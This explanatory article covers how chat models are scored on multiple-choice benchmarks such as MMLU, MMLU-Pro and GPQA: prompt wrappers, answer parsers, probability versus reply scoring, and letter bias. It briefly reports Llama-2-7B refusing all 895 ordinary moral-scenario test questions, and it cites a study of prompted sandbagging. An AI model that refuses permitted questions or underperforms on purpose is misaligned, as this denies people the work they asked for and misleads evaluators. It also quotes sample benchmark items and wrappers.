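# Standard answer formats for testing chat models on multiple-choice questions

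## What happens when a chat model takes a multiple-choice test?

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with labelled options and one correct choice. Researchers and companies use these tests to find out what language models know and how well they reason. The format is attractive partly because grading looks trivial. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues chose it for *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because free text is hard to evaluate, whereas a choice among four letters is either right or wrong.

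Grading a chat model's answers is harder than it looks. Developers train chat models to converse, so the model responds to a question in writing, and a program has to work out which letter it chose.

Three benchmarks appear often in research on this problem. MMLU, built by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removed the easiest MMLU questions, added harder ones and raised the number of options to as many as ten, for 12,032 questions in all. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its makers picked them from a pool of 448 because, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), both expert annotators got them right and most skilled non-experts got them wrong.

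### How a language model produces a reply

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for a family of models from Alibaba, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. A chatbot writes whole sentences by repeating this loop, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains.

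A setting called temperature controls how the program picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same reply every time. Above 0 it draws at random, favouring the likelier tokens, and scores vary from run to run. A higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance. In a 2026 lecture, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert reports three runs each of 14 models, with a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA and 0.22 on MMLU.

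A base model is trained only to continue text, while a chat model is further trained to follow instructions and reply in conversation. Reasoning models are chat models that write out long reasoning, often hidden, before the visible reply. Qwen puts a marker token at each end of the reasoning so that software can separate it from the reply.

The kind of model affects how evaluators write the prompt. A base model does badly when given the question alone, since nothing in the text shows that a single letter should follow. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore put up to five solved examples before each question. A prompt with such examples is called few-shot, and one without them is zero-shot. The largest version of GPT-3, a base model from 2020, scored 43.9% on MMLU with the examples and about 37.7% without them. Chat models can answer without examples, and Lambert dates the general switch to zero-shot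 testing to early 2025.

Chain of thought means writing out intermediate steps before giving the answer. Evaluators first got models to do this by giving them examples that included the steps. They soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt had much the same effect.

### One question from start to finish

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example from high-school mathematics: how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? The stored record contains the question, four options (A. 75, B. 76, C. 22, D. 23) and the key, which is the label of the correct option. The key is B because the list includes both ends, so it has 100 − 25 + 1 = 76 numbers. Option A is the answer someone would get by forgetting to add the 1.

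The evaluation software withholds the answer key and puts the question and options into a prompt wrapper, the fixed text that surrounds every question. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and publishes the results, gives a typical wrapper in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It opens with "Answer the following multiple choice question." The format instruction comes next. It requires the last line of the reply to have the form "Answer: A/B/C/D" and gives "Answer: A" as a sample. The question follows, then the options on separate lines, such as "A) 75" and "B) 76". The prompt contains no solved examples, so this is a zero-shot test.

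The model writes its reply. If all goes well, that is a sentence or two of arithmetic and then a line reading "Answer: B". A parser now searches the reply for an option label, usually with a regular expression, which is a formal text pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a capital letter. It returns B. The software compares B with the key, finds that they match and awards a point. (Evaluators can also skip the written reply and compare the probabilities that the model gives to the four letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3.)

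After the last question the software averages the points. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, put the whole procedure into symbols. Let $q_i$ be question number $i$, $C_i$ its options and $a_i$ its key. The model $f$ turns the question and options into a reply, and the extraction method $s$ turns the reply into a label $\hat{c}_i$:

$$\hat{c}_i = s\big(f(q_i, C_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(f,s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = a_i]$$

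The term $\mathbb{1}[\hat{c}_i = a_i]$ is 1 when the extracted label equals the key and 0 otherwise, so accuracy is the share of the $N$ questions on which the two match. Accuracy depends on both $f$ and $s$, so changing the parser can change a model's accuracy even if the model stays the same. The wrapper also affects accuracy, through the text that $f$ receives.

Any accuracy figure should come with the chance level, the average score from blind guessing. This is 25% with four options and 10% with ten. On MMLU-Pro it is slightly above 10%, because 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options. GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU is about what a person would get by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest.

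### Three ways of writing B

Suppose three chat models get the question about the list, and none ends with the required line. One replies with just the letter "B". Another writes, "Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, but the list includes both ends, so it holds 76 numbers." The third does some arithmetic and finishes with `\boxed{B}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around the letter. Training data may explain some of this variety. Lambert notes that one well-known collection of mathematics solutions uses boxed answers, while another uses "The answer is:".

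A person marking by hand would give all three the point. What a program does depends on its rules:

| Reply | Person | Accepts only "Answer:" and a letter | Artificial Analysis' patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare letter | B | nothing found | B |
| Paragraph ending in "76 numbers" | B | nothing found | nothing found |
| Boxed letter | B | nothing found | B |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 67% |

The paragraph is the difficult one to score because it contains no option label. Searching for the text of the options would not show which one the model chose, because the paragraph also contains 75, which is option A.

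Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of published models, uses a rule close to the strict one in the table. On GPQA Diamond, it requires the form "Answer: {LETTER}" and gives no points for anything else. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 also got 15%, and open-mistral-7b got 13%. All three scores are well below the 25% that guessing would earn, which Epoch AI attributes to poor formatting. A model that guessed blindly and used the required form in only 60% of its replies would score 15%. A score like that barely measures how much chemistry the model knows.

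A model can also lose points when the parser does extract text from its reply. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told 36 chat models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer. They scored the replies with regular expressions and compared the results with the judgments of a large language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen-3 32B scored 23.8 points lower with the regular expressions and ranked nearly 18 places lower. Only half a point of that loss came from replies in which the parser found no answer. In nearly all the other cases, the parser extracted text that didn't match the key. For instance, a program that requires an exact match would reject "B) 76" when the key is "B". Gemma-3 4B lost no points and rose about six places, mostly because other models fell.

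Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues argue that a score for knowledge or reasoning should not depend on how well a model follows instructions. They agree that following instructions is a skill, and one could argue that a model that ignores a plain request deserves to lose the point. But their view seems right, at least for a benchmark presented as a science test, because readers who see 15% on GPQA Diamond will take it as a measure of the model's scientific ability.

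Small losses matter too, now that the best models score near the maximum. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3% at its top setting, one point ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. One point on a 198-question test is about two questions, so two misread replies could account for the whole gap. Vals AI has stopped running new models on the benchmark for its *GPQA Diamond* page because scores have saturated.

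### Two demands on the reply

The obvious remedy, having the model write only one letter, makes the answer hard for a program to misread but can lower the model's score. A model generates its reply token by token, so if the letter has to come first, there are no written steps for it to build on. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro when it answered directly and 72.6% with chain of thought. The gain depends heavily on the questions. On the original MMLU, which relies more on recall, chain of thought raised GPT-4o's score only from 87.2% to 88.7%, and the smaller Llama-3-8B's score fell from 66.6% to 62.7%.

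Evaluators want a reply that a program can read, but they also want the model to be able to reason in it, at least on hard questions. A longer and freer reply gives the parser more chances to go wrong. Molfese and colleagues had people read a sample of replies from eight small chat models and note which option each reply chose, then checked a set of 18 regular expressions against the human readings. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches due to chance, scaled so that 100 is perfect. Agreement was 97.9 when the prompt demanded a fixed format and 84.3 when it asked for chain of thought and left the format open. The human readers also agreed with one another slightly less on the open-format replies (97.0, against 98.7 with the fixed format), so a little of the difficulty comes from the replies themselves.

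As a compromise, most current wrappers specify a format only for the final line of the model's response, as Artificial Analysis does. The wrapper for Tülu 3, a chat model that Lambert helped train in 2024, also asks for concise reasoning and gives the required closing phrase both before and after the question.

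## Should the answer be read from the model's probabilities or from its reply?

Probability scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with GPT-3. It needs no parser, always yields an option and takes little compute, since the model processes the prompt but generates no text. However, a chat model's most probable letter often differs from the option it chooses in its written reply, which is what users see.

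### Three scoring rules

The simplest form of probability scoring compares the option labels. The prompt $x$ lists the options and ends with "Answer:", and a program looks up how probable each letter is as the next token:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{t \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(t \mid x)$$

The program ignores every other token, even one that is far more probable than any of the letters.

Evaluators can also compare the full texts of the options. Let $a_i$ be the text of option $i$, made up of $n_i$ tokens. The program appends this text to the prompt and reads off the probability of each token, given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text. In practice programs add logarithms, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately:

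$$\ell_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \log P\big(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^1, \dots, a_i^{j-1}\big)$$

The option with the highest $\ell_i$ counts as the model's answer. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so extra tokens tend to lower the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage. A common correction is to divide by the number of tokens and compare the averages, $\ell_i / n_i$.

Suppose one option consists of three long, common words, which take up 3 tokens and 24 bytes (a byte stores one plain letter). Its log-probabilities sum to −6. A second option consists of short, rare pieces, which take up 8 tokens and 30 bytes. Its log-probabilities sum to −8. If the question were removed from the prompt, the sums would be −9 for the first option and −14 for the second.

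| Rule | 3-token option | 8-token option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −6 | −8 | 3-token |
| Average per token | −6/3 = −2 | −8/8 = −1 | 8-token |
| Average per byte | −6/24 = −0.25 | −8/30 ≈ −0.27 | 3-token |
| Gain from seeing the question | −6 + 9 = 3 | −8 + 14 = 6 | 8-token |

The 3-token option is about 7.4 times as probable as its rival by the sum, yet it loses under two of the four rules. *Multiple choice normalization*, from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, explains who used which rule. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, shared software that runs many models on many benchmarks, reports accuracy by the plain sum and by the average per byte. It omits the average per token because two models that give a text the same probability would get different scores if they split it into different numbers of tokens. OpenAI used the average per token for most of GPT-3's tests. It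 used the gain from seeing the question for three of them, and its only justification was that this improved the scores.

None of these corrections is neutral. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and unfairly favours long answers. Oostermeijer proposes specifying in advance how probable each answer length is and using that to compute each option's probability. On the Italian benchmark *Evalita-LLM* (2025), most models unexpectedly scored lower with the average per byte than with the plain sum when the options differed slightly in length. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) reports that, for very small models, averaging per character often beat averaging per token on two common-sense benchmarks. Scoring only the labels avoids the problem because they are all the same length, which is why *PalmX 2025*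 (2025), a competition on Arabic and Islamic culture, used label scoring.

Text scoring, in which a parser extracts the label from a written reply, needs none of these corrections.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023

In 2023 the choice of rule changed which model came first in a public ranking. Users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models that anyone can download, noticed that Meta's base model LLaMA-65B was scoring far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face found that Meta had adapted the original code by MMLU's makers, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's Harness. To compare them, Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and through HELM, a third program from Stanford. All three put five solved examples before each question.

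| | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | Names the subject | Names the subject | None |
| Word before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Word before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| Scoring rule | Most probable of the four letters | Generated letter must match the key | Most probable letter and option text together |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
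| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B scored seven or eight points higher than Falcon-40B with the original code and with HELM, but four points lower with the Harness. The eight models' scores also fell in a narrower range with the Harness (33% to 53%) than with the original code (25% to 64%).

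The original code's scores and HELM's never differed by more than 2.4 points on any model, although HELM's rule is stricter because it compares the right letter with all tokens, not just the other three letters. In an example from Hugging Face, the right letter is more probable than the other three, but the most probable token is the word "Zygote", so the original code awards the point and HELM does not. Such cases must have been rare, because a base model nearly always continues with a letter after five examples that each end in one.

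Part of LLaMA's loss had another cause. In the leaderboard's discussion thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a contributor reported a fault in how the Harness split text into tokens, which seemed to affect only LLaMA models. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% with a later version of the Harness, but the published numbers don't show how much of the gain came from fixing the fault. The fault can't explain all the differences between the original code and the Harness, because Falcon-7B is not a LLaMA model and its score also differed by almost ten points between the two.

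Contributors to the Harness then changed its MMLU test to resemble the original code, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard. Hugging Face's staff declined to name a best method. Comparing only the four letters gave the highest scores overall, but they noted that restricting the possible answers also helps models, perhaps too much when the models are weak.

### First tokens and written replies

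All eight models in that comparison were base models. A chat model may open with "Sure!" or "The correct answer is", and label scoring then compares letters that the model was unlikely to write next. Suppose the next token is "The" with probability 0.55, "Sure" with 0.25, "A" with 0.06, "C" with 0.04, and "B" and "D" with 0.01 each. Label scoring picks A, with 50% confidence if the four letters' probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. But "A" may score highest because it can begin a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C", an example from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025).

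A group based at LMU Munich measured how often the two methods disagree. (The surnames overlap with those of the MMLU-Pro team, but these are different people.) Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six chat models questions from MMLU and 414 survey questions on public issues. They presented each question ten times with the options in a different order. For every reply they recorded the most probable label at the first token and the option chosen in the text, which they extracted with a language model trained for the purpose. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, used much the same method on MMLU and added Gemma-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Google. The MMLU results below come from zero-shot prompts that asked for a single letter and nothing else:

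| Chat model | Share of answers on which the methods disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% or 43.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

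The two papers report different figures for Llama-2-7B's written replies. Reading Gemma's answers from its first tokens gave an accuracy barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while its written replies were right on half the questions. Accuracy figures also hide much of the disagreement between the two methods. Llama-2-7B's two scores are 6 to 8 points apart, but the methods picked different options on half of the questions. The gap in scores is smaller because many disagreements are between two wrong answers, and others offset each other, with each method right on some questions that the other gets wrong.

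This is partly because some replies open with something other than the answer. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models always began with a space, so *Look at the Text* also took probabilities from the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2. These probability-based answers were slightly more stable when the question changed in trivial ways, but still less stable than the written answers.

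Refusals also make the two methods disagree. Llama-2-7B refused all 895 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, but label scoring still assigned it a letter for each one. On the survey questions it refused up to half the time, and the two methods disagreed on as many as 66% of its answers. In a knowledge test, text scoring counts each refusal as an error, even if the model could have answered correctly, while label scoring credits the model with answers that no user would receive.

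Examples in the prompt can also distort the first token. One of the prompts in *My Answer is C* contained a dummy question with the line "Answer: C". With that prompt, the first-token method recorded C for about 85% of Llama-2-70B's answers to the survey questions, compared with 32% with an instruction to start with a letter. The model's written replies were spread more evenly across the options.

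Written answers were more consistent than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* measured this with entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 2 if its answers spread evenly over four options. Gemma's entropy was 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by written reply, and Llama-2-7B's was 1.04 and 0.68. Mistral-7B v0.2, whose first tokens and replies agreed most often in the study, had an entropy of 0.52 by both methods.

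Label scoring can give a higher score than generated answers. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) compared generated answers with label scoring and full-text scoring on ten models. Llama-2-7B-chat got 40.0% on MMLU from its generated answers, 41.3% from labels and 46.3% from full option texts. Its most probable label matched its generated answer 81% of the time, compared with 49% in the Munich studies. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the match was lower, at 39% compared with 85% to 90% in the Munich studies. The prompts differed, and Lyu and colleagues ended theirs with "The correct answer is". How well first tokens match replies therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

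A partial remedy is to start the model's reply with words such as "my answer is:" and then read the letter probabilities. Cappelletti and colleagues tried this on eight chat models and 14 benchmarks. Without this opening, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid label on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Choosing the most probable of the four letters still gave 63.1% accuracy, so the letter probabilities were informative even when the model was not about to write a letter. With the opening, the share of valid labels rose to 99.3% and accuracy to 68.4%. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. Asking for only the label in the prompt was less reliable, and it lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy from 65.1% to 58.1%. But the added opening raised Phi-4-14B's share of valid labels only from 10.7% to 41.2%, and it forces every model to answer before writing out any reasoning.

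For a chat model, the reply is better to score than the probabilities. Users see the reply, and the evidence suggests that it is also the steadier measure. The mismatch between the two was smaller in larger Llama 2 models, so current models may show less of it than these older, smaller ones. But checking this requires generating the replies, and a tester who has them can score them directly. Developers of test software have also moved toward scoring replies. For example, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) scored generated letters.

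### The space before the letter

Label scoring also depends on how the evaluator handles the space before the answer letter. Llama 3.1 has one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front. An evaluator can therefore produce the same visible text in two ways, either by ending the prompt with "Answer:" and looking up the letters with a space attached, or by putting the space in the prompt and looking up the bare letters.

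*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared scoring the bare letter ("D") with scoring the letter and the space before it (" D") on 15 models. The bare letter is the same token as the label in the list of options, whereas the letter with its space is what the tokenizer normally produces from the text "Answer: D". The letter with its space gave higher MMLU accuracy for every model, and the gain was statistically significant for all but two or three. Most gains were small, but Llama-3.1-8B went from 61.5% to 63.9%, a larger change than the study got by shuffling the options.

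Small gains changed which model scored higher. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct led Qwen-2.5-72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with bare letters, but Qwen led by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space attached. Across six benchmarks, the largest difference for Qwen-2.5-72B was 11.7 points.

The effect disappears if the options are labeled with numbers, because Llama 3.1 treats the space and the digit as separate tokens either way. It also nearly disappears when the model reasons first. With chain of thought, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 69.6% with bare letters and 70.1% with the space attached, which is not a significant difference. *Mind the Gap* recommends attaching the space to the letter, which seems a sensible default. Text scoring avoids the problem, since both tokens print as the same letter.

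### Where evaluators still use probabilities

Base models are the main case. A developer who wants to compare training data may test small models many times during training, long before they can hold a conversation. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, studied how best to run such tests, using 26 models of two billion parameters and 80 tasks in four languages. They preferred scoring methods whose results rise during training, are well above chance and rank the models consistently from one checkpoint to the next.

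Lettered options worked badly for models this small. Showing only the question and scoring the full text of each option won 76% of its comparisons with other formats, while lettered options won 20%. Small models have not yet learned to connect an answer with its letter, which may also be why weak models did better under the old Harness rule. On three models with seven to nine billion parameters, the gap narrowed to 61% for full-text scoring and 38% for lettered options, but three models is a small sample.

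Accuracy was also a poor measure at this stage. If the probability of the right answer rises from 5% to 24% while a wrong answer stays at 25%, the model has learned something but its accuracy hasn't changed. Scoring by the probability of the right answer did better in 93% of comparisons for the small models and 63% for the larger ones. These choices can determine which data a developer buys or builds. In one example from Qian and colleagues, two defensible set-ups ranked the same six Norwegian models in largely opposite orders.

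Reading the answer from the probabilities takes little compute, so researchers still use this method for small chat models as well. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) studies how to send each question to the most suitable of eight models with about 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It scores the multiple-choice questions by the letter probabilities, which takes one pass through each model per question.

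Probabilities also indicate how confident the model is, which a bare "Answer: B" does not. In *First Token Probability Guided RAG for Telecom Question Answering* (2025), answers with a higher first-token probability were more often correct, so the system used that probability to adjust the background documents it gave the model. Such uses require good calibration, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. Calibration also depends on how the labels are scored. In *Mind the Gap*, attaching the space to the letter cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Gemma-3-4B from 7.4 points to 1.7.

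Letter probabilities are a poor fit for reasoning models. These models begin a reply with a long working-out, so the probabilities at the first token reflect an answer given without the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. An evaluator can let the model finish its reasoning and compute the probabilities afterwards. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, does this by placing the question, the model's own reasoning and the correct answer in one sequence. But generating the reasoning uses the compute that reading probabilities was meant to save. The probabilities may also be less informative, since a model that has just written "so it must be B" will give B a probability close to 1 whether or not B is right. In *Mind the Gap*, the gap between Llama-3.1-8B's confidence and accuracy rose from 0.5 points when it answered directly to 3.75 after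 chain of thought. The Harness has adapted to reasoning models through text scoring. According to EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), it gained an option in July 2025 to strip the reasoning from a reply.

Many commercial models have to be scored from their replies, because their interfaces do not give evaluators the probabilities they need. *CxMP* (2026), a test of grammatical understanding, compares the probabilities of two sentences. For GPT-5 it had to label the sentences A and B and ask which was more likely, which tests the model's judgement about probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, scores open models by the probability of each option's full text and closed models by their written answers. Any gap between open and closed models therefore includes the effect of the scoring method, and the results for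 Gemma-7B show that changing the method can change a score by 20 points.

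## How is a prompt that asks for a fixed answer format built?

An evaluator who scores written replies needs every model to mark its choice in a way that a program can find. The prompt wrapper must get models to do this. A complete wrapper has a system message, a task sentence, a format instruction, sometimes a few solved examples, and the question with its options. Software then puts the whole prompt into a chat template. Few published wrappers use every part.

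### What each part does

The task sentence states what the model should do with the text that follows, and many benchmark items make little sense without it. One item in the *MMLU* test from Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for the UK AI Security Institute's software Inspect, consists of the words "The pleura" and four options that complete the sentence. A chat model that received only those two words might describe the lining of the lungs.

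The format instruction fixes the form of the answer and its place in the reply, which models otherwise choose for themselves.

The wrapper adds labels and line breaks to the benchmark's question and options. Inspect adds the letters automatically, so Inspect's *Solvers* warns developers to leave them out of the stored options. Otherwise, the prompt would contain duplicate labels, such as "A) A. 75".

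A system message gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. For GPQA, OpenAI's testing library simple-evals sends "You are a helpful assistant." to models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and no system message to reasoning models. Some evaluators put the format instruction in the system message. Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines, uses it to ask for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, each on a labelled line. Some models don't accept system messages, including OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, according to simple-evals. For such models, Artificial Analysis moves the text to the start of the user's message, though it is simpler to put it there for every model.

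A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, in which special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. This layout is called the chat template, and the evaluator rarely writes it. Developers train the model on text laid out this way, and without the markers it may continue the question instead of answering it, for instance by adding a fifth option. OpenAI's *gpt oss* explains that common software applies the right layout to the company's open models automatically, but developers who bypass that software must add it themselves. Epoch AI lists outdated chat templates among the reasons that the same model can get different scores from different hosting companies.

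### Published wrappers compared

Evaluators word these parts differently even for the same test. Epoch AI copied the GPQA prompts from several programs, including simple-evals, OpenAI's testing code for gpt-oss, and one of several templates in EleutherAI's Harness. The table compares these prompts with the wrappers that Inspect Evals uses for MMLU and Artificial Analysis uses for GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

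| Wrapper | Required form | Place of the instruction | Asks for reasoning | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple-evals | `Answer: $LETTER` on the last line | Before the question | Yes | A) |
| gpt-oss | Final answer as 'A', 'B', 'C' or 'D' | After the options | No | (A) |
| EleutherAI's Harness | None | None | Yes | (A) |
| Inspect Evals | `ANSWER: $LETTER` as the whole reply | Before the question | Not by default | A) |
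| Artificial Analysis | `Answer: A/B/C/D` on the last line | Before the question | No | A) |

The Harness template ends with "Let's think step by step:" and doesn't specify an answer format, so its parser has to handle answers in different forms. The default temperature is 0 in the Harness, 0.5 in simple-evals and 1.0 in the gpt-oss code.

The Inspect Evals wrapper is the strictest because the required line must be the entire reply. By default it also cuts the reply off after 16 tokens, so a model that opens with a sentence of explanation may not get to the answer letter. On a sample of 200 MMLU questions, GPT-5.1 scored 84%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%. According to Inspect Evals, Gemini worked through the problems instead of answering directly, and it also timed out before finishing the sample. The 0% is not a measure of Gemini's knowledge, since the same model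 scored 92.9% on Inspect Evals' version of GPQA, a much harder test for which chain of thought is on by default.

Letter-only replies can work with models that reason before their visible reply. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 98.6% when told to give only a letter and 98.8% with no format instruction, and none of the eight models' scores changed significantly. But an evaluator who tests many models can't assume that all of them will reason first or follow the instruction, so it is safer to let them write out their reasoning and ask for the letter on the last line.

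Evaluators also have to show the model what the answer line looks like. Most use a placeholder such as `$LETTER`, which favours no option but which a weak model may copy literally. Artificial Analysis lists the letters, "Answer: A/B/C/D", and gives a sample line, "Answer: A". This is clearer, and the company reports that it validated the prompt against alternatives. But the sample shows only one option's letter. The Munich group found that a dummy question answered "C" pushed Llama-2-70B's first tokens heavily towards C, so a sample letter could have a similar, if weaker, effect. Also, if a model copied the list in full, Artificial Analysis' main pattern would record an A.

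Two of the five wrappers ask for step-by-step reasoning. The request matters for chat models that would otherwise answer immediately, given how much GPT-4o gained from chain of thought on MMLU-Pro. It does little for reasoning models, which may be why OpenAI's later gpt-oss code leaves it out. Ku also tried a long prompt that cast the model as an expert instructor and told it to eliminate the wrong answers one by one, but this made no significant difference overall.

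A plain line isn't the only way to set off an answer:

- A box (`\boxed{}`) is common in mathematics tests. Artificial Analysis asks for one both before and after each problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.
- Tags are a pair of markers, one before the letter and one after. They help most when the answer runs over several lines, because the parser can see where it stops.
- JSON is a data format with named fields, such as `{"answer": "B"}`. It suits programs that need several pieces of information at once. If the explanation goes into a field too, a single stray quotation mark can make the whole reply unreadable.

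A plain line is enough for a one-letter answer and is the format least likely to fail. Every wrapper in the table that specifies a layout uses one.

### Solved examples

A model can learn an answer format from solved examples, without any instruction. In a few-shot prompt from Lambert, the solved questions end with a line such as "Correct Answer: (A)". The new question stops at "Correct Answer:", so the most likely continuation is a letter in brackets. The examples for MMLU-Pro, by Wang and colleagues, follow a longer pattern. Each answer starts with "Let's think step by step", gives a few sentences of reasoning and closes with a phrase such as "The answer is (D)." A model that continues the pattern will reason first and finish with a phrase that a parser can find.

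Examples can still help chat models. Inspect Evals has a second version of its MMLU test that first shows the model five solved questions, laid out as earlier messages in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54.5% on this version, up from 36% without the examples. Five examples are unlikely to have taught it enough about the subjects to explain that gain, so most of it probably came from seeing the format. The examples didn't change the scores of GPT-5.1 (84%) or Gemini 3 Pro (0%).

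The solved examples in a prompt have to use the same answer format as the instruction. In the Inspect Evals version, each message asks for "ANSWER:" in capitals, but the replies in the examples use "Answer: D". A parser that accepts only capitals would reject a reply that copied the examples' format exactly.

OpenAI describes few-shot and role-playing prompts ("You are an expert software programmer...") as carryovers from base models and from models that were worse at following instructions. For simple-evals, it chose zero-shot prompts with simple instructions because they better reflect how people use the models. Artificial Analysis gives much the same reason. Examples also make each prompt longer and can bias the model toward certain answer letters. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that LLaMA-30B chose C too rarely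 without examples and too often with five.

### Do models prefer certain letters?

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models on MMLU and two other benchmarks. In one experiment they moved the right answer of every MMLU question to A, then to B, and so on. A model that ignored the order would score the same each time. The results for four of the models were:

| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
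|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 51.5% | 38.3% | 38.9% | 55.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With the answer options in their original order, LLaMA-30B scored 14 points below GPT-3.5-turbo. With every right answer at A, it scored three points above. This is an extreme case, since no sensible benchmark puts all its right answers under one letter. But the preference for certain letters also appeared on a sample with equal numbers of right answers under each letter, where LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%.

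Earlier researchers had mostly blamed position, on the theory that a model favours whichever option comes first or last. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had found performance swings of 13% to 85% across option orders, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). Position and letter normally go together, since A is always first, so Zheng and colleagues separated them. For each letter, they computed the share of questions the model got right when that letter was the correct answer. They then took the standard deviation of these shares, which is 0 for a model that does equally well on every letter.

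GPT-3.5-turbo's spread on MMLU was 5.5 points. Scrambling the labels, so that the options might be lettered B, D, A, C from top to bottom, barely changed it (5.1). Removing the labels and having the model write out the chosen option cut it to 1.0, so the letters caused most of the preference in this model. But LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still had marked preferences without labels.

Dropping the labels is a poor remedy, though, because it lowered accuracy for most models and removes the letter that the parser extracts. Other labels didn't reliably help either. Numbers reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's spread to 3.8 but lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points, and letters in brackets raised the spread to 8.1. Numbers are also ambiguous when the options are themselves numbers, since "Answer: 2" might mean the second option or the value 2. Telling the model that the options had been shuffled and to consider them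 fairly left the spread at 6.1, and chain of thought left it at 4.5.

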